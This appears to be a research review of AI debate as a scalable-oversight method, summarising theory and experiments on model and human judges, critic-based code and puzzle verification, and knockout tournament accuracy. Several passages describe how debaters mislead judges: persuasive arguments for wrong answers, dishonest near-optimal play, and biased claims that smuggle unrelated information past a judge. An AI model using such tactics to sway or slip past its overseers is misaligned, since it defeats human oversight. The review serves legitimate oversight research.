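None of these theorems gives a value for match accuracy. They describe debaters that are optimal or have reached an equilibrium through training, while a tournament usually relies on copies of a model that are prompted to debate but not trained for it. Irving and colleagues didn't intend a trained system to debate when answering questions, since it could just give its answer. They also warn that near-optimal play might not be honest.

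Doubly-efficient debate is the most relevant result for ordinary candidates, because a page of algebra or a short program is already written out in full. Obfuscation is a greater threat when a solution relies on something it doesn't show, such as an exhaustive search or a cited theorem, or when the candidate is a research proposal. Prover-estimator debate is a poor fit for mathematical proofs because a proof depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for such claims instead.

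Even with a short solution, the debater has to find the flaw and the judge has to recognise it. Suppose the debater for the correct candidate finds the real flaw in 70% of matches, and the judge guesses in the rest. If the judge rules correctly 90% of the time when shown the flaw, match accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the judge does so only 60% of the time, match accuracy is 0.57, and finding the flaw in every match would raise it only to 0.60.

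When both debaters are copies of one model, a wrong candidate can't win merely because its advocate is more skilled. But the judge can still make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who already believes a false claim may not listen to the refutation. The copies' shared blind spots can also keep the honest debater from seeing a flaw. Both debaters then accept the false step, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

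Another problem is that the theorems protect a correct calculation, while a tournament is meant to select a correct answer. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side writes its own correct calculation. In a match, the debater inherits a candidate that may have the right answer but a mistake in its working. The opponent can then point to a real flaw, so the debater has to repair the step and the judge has to accept that the answer still holds. Even when the verdict is correct, the arguments behind it may not be reliable. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show in a mathematical model that a debater can slightly bias its claims to convey something unrelated to the question and still win. This matters if people later read the winning arguments as an explanation.

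A wrong candidate can win a debate if its opponent is also wrong. Suppose two 1,024-step calculations contain the same mistake at step 100, and one of them contains another at step 700. The debaters agree on every value up to step 699, so the halving leads to step 700. The judge checks that step correctly and rules for the candidate that made only the first mistake, even though that candidate is also wrong. If all 16 candidates in a knockout are wrong, a wrong candidate will win all four of its matches.

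## Experiments in which debaters defend assigned answers

An experimenter can measure match accuracy directly by giving one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, then counting how often the judge picks the right one. The usual reference point is the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues with hidden science-fiction stories. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and each wrong answer was the most tempting one the dataset offered for that question. In the main results, GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters, writing 16 drafts of each speech.

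A model judge given only the question and the two answers was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and people were right 60% of the time. After a debate, the model was right 76% of the time and people 88%. Khan and colleagues also tried consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks questions. With consultancy, the model was right 54% of the time and people 78%. A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate improved the model's accuracy by a little under two thirds as much as reading the story did.

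A year earlier, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested the same kind of match with 19 people as the debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). Judges in the debates saw an average of 3.5% of the story, through quotations. No group of judges answered without help, but nearly all the judges considered the two answers about equally likely before reading any arguments.

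Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 argued in place of humans. Human judges were right after 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. This is partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When it was the only adviser and had the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human advisers. It was also bad at debating. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, and judges gave it low marks for responding to its opponent. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters added consultancy and GPT-4 some months into the study, and the group of debaters changed over that time.

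The experimenters also reviewed the about 25 human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, and found several kinds of mistake, sometimes in the same debate. Although the debaters were practised, in 46% of these debates the one defending the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, that debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

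### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Hiding the story from the judge favours debate, because any accurate quotation gives the judge new information. A tournament judge can see both candidate answers, so the debaters can only point out what it has overlooked or misunderstood. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge and the debaters had the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models served as judges.

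The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone. It leaves out the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge and where debate made no significant difference.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.04) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
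| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Better | Worse |

Debate made results worse in the bottom right cell, which is the closest to a tournament in which copies of one model write, argue and judge. Khan and colleagues had also found no gain from debate in a smaller test where the judge was the same model as the debaters and nothing was hidden from it. Even in tests with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

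Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly to blame. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is a less familiar task, and fine-tuning on it might help. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference, and telling the judges to reason before giving a verdict either lowered accuracy or had no clear effect. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

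Kenton and colleagues tested a variant relevant to shared blind spots, in which one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent was assigned the other answer. When the chosen answer was wrong, judges rejected it much more often than when a single adviser defended its own choice unopposed. When the chosen answer was right, they accepted it somewhat less often. An opponent therefore makes it less likely that the judge will accept the model's mistakes, which matters in a tournament when the most common candidate is wrong. But the debater's own choice was right on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so a judge that always agreed with it would have scored 84% without reading the debate.

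### Whether better debaters make judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters help the judge or just make wrong answers more convincing. They built 20 debaters from four models, varying how much the arguments were selected and revised, and ran them against one another. They gave each debater an overall Elo rating, as well as separate ratings for matches where it defended the right answer and matches where it defended the wrong one. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

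The gap between those two ratings measures the advantage of defending the truth. When two copies of the same debater argue, their general skill cancels out and only this gap matters. A gap of zero predicts that the judge is right half the time, a gap of 100 points predicts 64%, and a gap of 200 predicts 76%. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters had larger gaps, and that judges were more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued. With a single adviser, however, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

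This is encouraging because the procedure chose arguments by a model's prediction of what the judge would find convincing, without an answer key, and still helped the debater defending the right answer more. A likely reason is that better debaters are better at finding quotations, and the story contains more good quotations for the right answer. If so, the effect should be weaker when there is no hidden text to search.

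Kenton and colleagues' results fit that explanation. All five of their debaters did better when they defended the right answer, but the advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. Judges became a little more accurate with stronger debaters when there was a hidden article, but the debaters differed much less without one.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found no effect of debater skill. They treated debate as a game that the judge wins by choosing correctly, and gave each model separate ratings as judge and as debater. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a model's rating as judge rose with its general ability while its rating as debater stayed flat. Results were similar on the science-fiction questions and on a logic task. On a set of yes/no questions, both ratings were mostly flat. On this evidence, a system with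 only one strong model should use it as the judge.

Engels and colleagues also estimated what happens when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena scores, which come from people choosing between two models' replies. A 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven. The estimate assumes that oversight proceeds in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and that every stage has to succeed. With the best number of stages, the estimated chance of success at a 400-point gap was 51.7%, and it approaches 50%, the same as a coin flip, as the gap grows.

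That number is calculated from lines fitted to the ratings, so it is less reliable than a count of verdicts. It also matters little for a tournament whose judge and debaters are copies of one model, since the gap between them is zero. It matters more when a tournament uses a small judge to save money, or when human judges decide problems they couldn't solve themselves.

### Debaters who believe the wrong answer

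In all of these experiments, the "honest" debater is the one assigned the right answer, whether or not the model believes it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied the models' beliefs instead. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

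All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the side they had originally chosen. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without knowing which side that model had chosen, it rated the arguments for the other side as clearer and more relevant.

The higher ratings could also come from the judge's own views. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different models arguing, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's views played a large part. If the judge mostly shared the debaters' views, which is plausible for models with similar training, it would usually already favour the side each debater preferred. The ratings would be higher even if belief had no effect on how well a model argues.

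The experiment can't measure match accuracy because its questions have no agreed answers. But either explanation would be a problem in a match between 240 and 552 where every participant is a copy of a model that tends to answer 552. The debater for 552 may argue more persuasively because that is the answer it would give itself, or the judge may favor 552 from the start. Either way, the model's usual answer has an advantage, which helps the correct candidate only when that answer is right.

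### Judges who start with an opinion

Two studies measured the judges' opinions before and after each debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing sources the experimenters supplied, and the judge could ask questions.

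Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies, in which they heard a single adviser. Of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue against it, only about half were still right at the end.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate was most useful to people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy with a single adviser. The difference for sceptics was 4.7 points. However, debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among people with mainstream views and raised it by five points among sceptics.

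Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the stated probabilities (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which judges listened to only one adviser. A judge who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the consultancy judges did. For a tournament that averages a judge's probabilities or uses them to seed later rounds, informative confidence may matter as much as accuracy.

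Rahman and colleagues then tried models as judges. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly, about the same as people. Its accuracy was 78.5% when its prompt included the background and COVID-19 views of one of the human participants and the debaters also knew that profile. It isn't obvious why giving a model a person's profile would make it a better judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) did more to separate the effect of the debate from what the judge already believed. The experimenters wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They recorded each participant's general belief about the topic, because it affects which statement sounds right. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s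 was only about exploratory research. About half the participants started with a true general belief and half with a false one.

The study had 507 participants in five experiments. Each person chose a statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One experiment tested a single adviser, and another tested an ordinary debate. A third followed the debate with a question about a related subtopic. The last two added a discussion, either among people or between one person and two models.

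In the ordinary debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started well below 50%, and a group that starts low partly by bad luck will tend to rise even if everyone guesses again, so the improvement is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The two groups' final accuracies are also close enough that chance could explain the difference, since each group apparently had fewer than 100 people.

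The discussion experiments give some reassurance, because their participants also answered before and after reading a debate, and started at about 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose in both experiments, from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither rise is significant after correction for the number of tests. A real benefit of around ten points seems likely. Accuracy on the question about a related subtopic was 58.4%, which is not significantly above chance, so it's unclear whether people learned anything they could apply beyond the statement being debated.

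### Model judges in the same study

The experimenters gave the same debates to eight models, all of which they considered less capable than the debaters. These are the results for six of them, without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
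| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.07) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The other two, small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, also became less accurate, though not significantly.

The title's contrast between people and models should be read with some care. The five larger models were right far more often than people both before and after the debates, probably because the facts were in their training data. They had little left to learn, far less than the people did. This does not explain Gemma's fall in accuracy. Gemma did fairly well before the debates but no better than chance afterwards, so the arguments seem to have overridden its prior knowledge.

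The experimenters also wrote false general beliefs into the models' instructions, to put the models in the same position as mistaken people. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are weak evidence about whether debate can correct a real mistake. The instructions told each model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, so some models may have kept the assigned view only because they were told to.

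The study also tested panels of judges. When groups of people voted after reading the debate, without discussing it, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion did not improve on the accuracy people had reached individually after the debate. Among panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not their own was right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% among panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. A tournament that uses several copies of one model as judges should therefore collect their votes separately.

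### What decides the result

The largest gains came where the judge lacked information that the debaters had. Khan and colleagues' judges gained 28 points because they couldn't see the story, and Rahman and colleagues' judges gained seven when the debaters could cite sources. Where model judges had the same material as the debaters, the effect ranged from a small gain to a large loss. If the information exists in a form the judge can read, giving it to the judge directly works better than having debaters pass it on. Debate is then useful only for pointing out what the judge could have noticed but didn't.

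*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate works best when the judge is moderately less capable than the debaters. Very weak judges can't tell which arguments are good, as happened with both Gemma models. A judge as capable as the debaters may already have noticed everything they would say, in which case a persuasive argument for the wrong answer can only hurt. This conclusion is tentative, because the experimenters didn't vary the gap in ability while holding everything else fixed, and people differ from small models in many ways besides ability.

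Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time by design. In the October 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was about 85% before it heard from anyone, 78.9% after debates and 76.6% after consultancies. Debate did slightly better than consultancy, but both left the judge less accurate than it was alone. Kenton and colleagues likewise say of their own results that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and that a more demanding test is whether debate beats a judge that answers alone. In a tournament, the equivalent baseline is a judge that compares the two candidate answers without a debate.

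When copies of one model fill every role in a tournament, the judge sees everything the debaters see and is as capable as they are, and the alternative to debate is for the judge to compare the answers directly. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a judge in that position was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. Debate might still help when answers show their working, because most of these debates were about short answers, with no steps that a debater could point to as wrong.

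## Experiments in which models debate their own solutions

In a tournament, the candidates are solutions that a model wrote itself, and the judge can read them in full. Elasky and Nakasako tested debate under these conditions in February 2026 and found that it mostly made a weak judge less accurate. In May, Elasky and colleagues reported that a critic greatly improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. The two studies used different judges, tasks and debate formats, which explains much of the gap between their results.

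### The February experiment

Elasky and Nakasako used a stronger model for the debaters and a weaker one from the same family as the judge. They paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. The debaters wrote solutions to coding tasks from BigCodeBench+, which come with software tests, and to ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge ruled on each solution separately, so it could pass both or fail both.

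The study compared seven formats. In six of them, the judge saw either one solution or two, presented alone, with a defence by each author, or with a debate. The debate was between the two authors when there were two solutions, and between the author and a critic when there was one. In the seventh format, the judge had to solve the problem without help. The formats with defences but no replies are a form of consultancy, and a harder baseline to beat than the usual form because each adviser defends a solution it chose.

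Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy under 16 conditions, which varied the dataset, the model family, the number of solutions, and whether debaters gave their first draft of each speech or the best of four. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 conditions and level with it in four. It was more accurate only in the condition with a single GPT-5-mini solution to each ARC-AGI puzzle and the best of four drafts, where the judge was right 80.1% of the time after debates and 75.0% after consultancies. With first drafts, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after debates and 78.0% after consultancies.

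The more important comparison for a tournament is between judging with debate and judging from the solutions alone. In nearly every condition, the judge was at least as accurate without debate, and on the coding tasks it was significantly more accurate without debate than with either kind. The judge did do better than when it solved the problem alone, but that gain came from reading a stronger model's solution, which a tournament judge would see anyway.

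### Two wrong solutions

Debate reduced the judge's accuracy most when both solutions were wrong. On the coding tasks with GPT-5 models, the judge correctly failed both in 62% of such cases after separate defences and in 11% after a debate. Across all wrong solutions in the two-solution format, the judge passed 30% when it saw no speeches, 39% after separate defences and 90% after debates.

Elasky and Nakasako think the exchange itself misleads the judge. When two debaters confidently answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that at least one must be right. Separate defences give the judge no dispute to settle, so it keeps more of its initial doubt. The changes in individual verdicts fit this account. Compared with showing the judge only the solutions, separate defences changed 4.6% of verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of the changes after debate, 76% made the verdict worse, for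 a net loss in accuracy of at least ten percentage points.

These cases were a small part of the coding data. Both GPT-5-mini solutions were correct in 82% of rounds, so at most 18% contained two wrong ones.

When both candidates in a knockout match are wrong, the judge's choice between them can't eliminate a correct answer. The judge's errors matter when the system has to check whether the final winner is correct, because a judge that passes 90% of wrong solutions would approve almost any winner. With this judge, a system would do better to check the winner by showing the solution without the debate that supported it.

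### Passing a solution and picking the better one

A judge can be good at choosing between two solutions but bad at deciding whether each one is correct. Suppose that, before a debate, the judge gives the correct candidate a 60% chance of being right and the wrong one 40%, and that the debate raises these to 85% and 65%. If the judge passes anything above 50%, it judges both candidates correctly before the debate but passes the wrong one after it. The correct candidate still has the higher score and would win the match.

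The February study scored verdicts, and Elasky and Nakasako's post gives no separate accuracy for contested matches, so readers can't tell how often the judge would have picked the right solution if it had to choose one. They mention preliminary signs that judges lean toward passing both solutions, which they consider especially damaging when only one is correct. This tendency would also harm a tournament that recorded only passes and fails.

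The cost of recording only passes and fails is easy to calculate. Suppose the system judges each candidate separately and tosses a coin when both pass or both fail. If correct candidates in contested matches pass with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, match accuracy is

p = ½ + ½(a − b).

This is also the formula for balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones. If b were 0.90 in contested matches, p could be at most 0.55, even if every correct candidate passed. b may be lower in those matches, since the problem was concentrated in rounds with two wrong solutions. Still, a tournament judge should pick the better candidate or give probabilities, instead of grading each one pass or fail.

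### A critic for each solution

The May study used the proposer-critic design described earlier, in which the judge rules on one solution at a time. Elasky and colleagues replaced BigCodeBench+ with 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, which has more reliable tests. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the earlier puzzle set.

They measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and wrong solutions, which gives the two classes equal weight. For the wrong solutions, F1 is twice the number the judge rightly fails, divided by the number of wrong solutions plus the total number it fails. F1 for the correct solutions is calculated the same way, using the solutions it passes. Suppose that 74 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge passes all of them. Its accuracy is 74%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, the average of 0.85 on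 the correct solutions and 0 on the wrong ones.

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone. It also shows two gains in macro-F1, in points out of 100. The first is from using full debate instead of consultancy. The second is from showing the judge the critic's opening statement along with the solution, rather than only the solution.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over solution only |
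|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a real effect of 3 to 5 points in the bottom two rows.

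Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from rejecting more wrong solutions. Qwen3.5-35B passed about 61% of wrong solutions after consultancies and 33% after debates, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed at about 5%. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected about 35% of correct solutions when it saw only the solution. When it also saw the critic's opening, it rejected only about 1% of them but passed somewhat more wrong ones.

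Debate still beat consultancy by 13 to 14 points on the three pairings that had gained on macro-F1 when the team recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, which gives every judge that guesses at random 50%. Macro-F1 is open to objection here because it can favour a judge merely for passing and failing solutions in more even proportions, but that doesn't explain these results.

However, the size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and build its own test of the solution. A simpler prompt without those instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's score after consultancies but barely changed its score after debates, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate. The original instructions sometimes led the judge to invent errors. In one case, it rejected a correct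 program for a supposed indexing bug that the previous line of code explicitly prevented, though the author and the critic had both described the code correctly.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held for the three pairings that gained and failed for the other two. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

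The critic's lead over the judge was close to zero in both pairings that didn't gain. It was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair. Whether the critic's model is better at checking solutions than at writing them doesn't predict the result, because this was true of every critic. The debater models solved 60–74% of problems and judged 76–91% of solutions correctly, but checking skill helps only if the judge doesn't already have it.

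Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label samples of transcripts to see whether judges did their own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in 78–100% of the correct verdicts Opus reviewed, whatever the format. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it was 61–67% without a critic and 25–53% with one. People haven't verified these labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

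One successful debate was about a program that had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program accepted any total of at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B re-ran the examples from the problem statement and judged the program correct. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a tree of three nodes with a total of 3. The smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program was wrong to accept 3.

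In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the program being debated printed 4 when the input was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge responded with a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0, although no such rule existed, and passed the program with 99% confidence.

Critics made mistakes too. On code, they objected to correct solutions in 3–11% of all rounds, usually because they traced the program wrongly. One critic skipped a step that updated a variable, then repeated the error after the author pointed it out. On the puzzles, critics objected to correct solutions in less than 2% of rounds. More often, they agreed with a wrong solution. They missed about a fifth of the wrong solutions in the best pairing and about half in the worst. The critic and author were the same model, so shared blind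 spots may explain some of the misses.

The condition about checking is doubtful. Both conditions failed together in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether judges need to check claims or only need a good critic to follow. Based on later figures, the team now suspects that its judges mainly accept the critic's verdict without checking it. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how often it labelled solutions correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. That drop was larger than for either judge that gained nothing from debate, though some of it occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems.

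Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that the critic's lead over the judge may just reflect broader differences in ability. They recommend measuring this lead on a small set of problems with known answers before using debate.

### Rebuttals

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals that followed made no measurable difference to macro-F1 and rarely changed a verdict. With Qwen3-4B as judge, rebuttals changed more verdicts, moving 104 from fail to pass and 28 from pass to fail, but macro-F1 did not improve. Dropping the rebuttals cut token use with the larger Qwen models from about 60,000 per problem to 31,000.

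This finding may not hold for every task. When Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used judges' scores to select among sampled solutions, adding a rebuttal round made the selected solution correct more often on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles but less often on formal proofs. Rebuttals might also help train debaters, which the May study didn't test.

### Mathematics

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the May paper because pilot debates showed a problem with grading only the final answer. In one debate, the author assumed without proof which sequence gave the maximum. The critic accepted the assumption, and the final answer was correct. A grader would count the critic as right, even though it had not checked the key step.

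In June 2026, the team added mathematics after all, using more than 700 olympiad-style problems for each pairing and correcting many of the answer labels. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Critic's opening | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
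| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The team counts the top two rows as successes because debate beat consultancy, which brings its total to five successes in eight pairings. Only the top row is a success by the standard a tournament needs. In all three pairings, consultancy did worse than showing the judge the solution alone, because one-sided defences led judges to accept wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate only recovered what consultancy had lost. For the smaller Qwen pair, full debate was five points worse than no speeches.

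### How both studies can be right

Weak judges are part of the explanation. Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate on code in either study, while all the judges that did gain in May were larger or more recent models. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, tended to pass whatever a debater defended, which resembles the failures of gpt-oss-20B.

The debate format also matters. When two authors each defend a solution and the judge grades the solutions separately, neither has much reason to look for the other's mistakes, so the team later dropped that format. A critic that has to agree or disagree with a solution must at least examine it. But having a critic wasn't enough in February, when the one-solution debates also lost to consultancy in most conditions.

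Elasky and colleagues now attribute the 90% figure to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in BigCodeBench. In one task, the instructions implied that the period from 1 to 10 January, inclusive, should produce ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters' solutions produced ten and the judge accepted them, but both failed the test. Cases like this would make debate look harmful when it had convinced the judge of something true. Elasky and Nakasako had repaired many tasks before the February experiment, but a later audit found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 original tasks, so they had probably missed some.

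Faulty tests can't explain all the losses in accuracy. Debates between two authors significantly reduced accuracy in six of eight comparisons with consultancy. Only four of the eight used coding tasks, so at least two of the losses were on ARC-AGI, where a solution is correct only if it matches the answer grid exactly. In their February post, Elasky and Nakasako had blamed credulous judges, not bad labels. Both explanations probably apply, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

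Together, the studies support the limited claim that a critic helps when it points out something the judge would otherwise miss and the judge is good enough to use it. A weak judge can do worse after reading a debate than after reading the solutions alone.

### What the gains could mean for a match

Neither study measured match accuracy, but the formula above gives a rough estimate from the error rates in the May study. The estimate assumes that the system judges each candidate separately and breaks ties at random.

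| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 64% | 83% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 74% | 88% | 89% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 62% | 75% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 77% | 75% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 73% | 75% | 73% |

The true values are probably lower in all three columns. The error rates cover all the problems, including easy ones whose correct solutions are easy to pass, but both candidates in a contested match answer the same problem, one that the model sometimes gets wrong. However, a judge that sees the candidates side by side might do better than separate verdicts would. The differences between columns are more informative than the percentages themselves.

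All of these judges are weaker than their debaters, whereas many tournaments use one model for every role. Elasky and colleagues tested that arrangement by having Qwen3.5-122B re-judge its own family's code debates. Its macro-F1 was 0.801 with only the solution and 0.847 with the critic's opening, a significant gain of 4.6 points but only a quarter of the weaker judge's gain. Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one, without any critic, had raised the score by 14 points. Even a small gain from debate is encouraging, because Kenton and colleagues had found mixed results when they compared debate with direct answering and hid nothing from the judge. The full solutions may have helped by giving the critic specific steps to test.

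Those 4.6 points might also come from consulting the model twice. The critic works through the solution on its own before the judge does, so the judge receives a second opinion along with an argument. To test whether extra computation explains debate's lead with the weaker judges, Elasky and colleagues added a second adviser that wrote and defended another solution. This didn't significantly help Qwen3.5-35B, and it made Qwen3-4B worse. But the second adviser never examined the first one's solution. A closer test would compare the critic-and-judge setup with a majority vote of several independent verdicts by the same model.

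## How match errors add up in a knockout

A single-elimination knockout among N candidates needs N − 1 matches, because each match removes one candidate. Matches in the same round can run in parallel, so 64 candidates need 63 matches but only six sequential rounds. The system draws the pairs at random. If a round starts with an odd number of candidates, one advances without a match. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) uses this rule in its bracket for grading exam answers and translations.

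### From one round to the next

Suppose each candidate still in the tournament is correct with probability f. The winner of the next match can be correct in two ways. Both candidates may be correct, which has probability f² and makes the verdict irrelevant. Or exactly one may be correct, which has probability 2f(1 − f), and the judge then picks it with probability p. So

next f = f² + 2f(1 − f)p.

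With f = 0.30 and p = 0.8, the chance that a match's winner is correct is 0.09 + 0.336 = 0.43 in the first round, then 0.57, 0.72 and 0.84 in the next three. A knockout among 16 candidates therefore returns a correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample.

Subtracting f from both sides gives the gain from one round, (2p − 1)f(1 − f). At p = 0.5 the gain is zero, and the tournament does no better than picking a candidate at random. Below 0.5 the gain is negative, so every round lowers f. With p = 0.4, f falls from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.16 over four rounds, so 15 matches roughly halve the chance of a correct answer.

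The formula makes three assumptions that are not quite true: the candidates are independent samples, the judge's errors in different matches are independent, and p is the same in every contested match.

### When few candidates are correct

The 84% figure is an average over many possible pools, which contain 4.8 correct candidates on average. If only one of the 16 candidates is correct, it has to win four contested matches in a row, which has probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. With two correct candidates placed at random, the chance that one of them wins is 0.63, and with four it is 0.83. So on the problem about k, where four of the 16 solutions give 240, a bracket with p = 0.8 would usually return 240.

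*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* tests a knockout on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for which correct candidates are scarce. Only 28% of the questions had a correct answer among the 16 from GPT-5.2, and the knockout returned a correct one on 15.3%. It therefore succeeded on only 55% of the questions where a correct answer was available, even though the judges picked the correct answer in 78.4% of contested matches.

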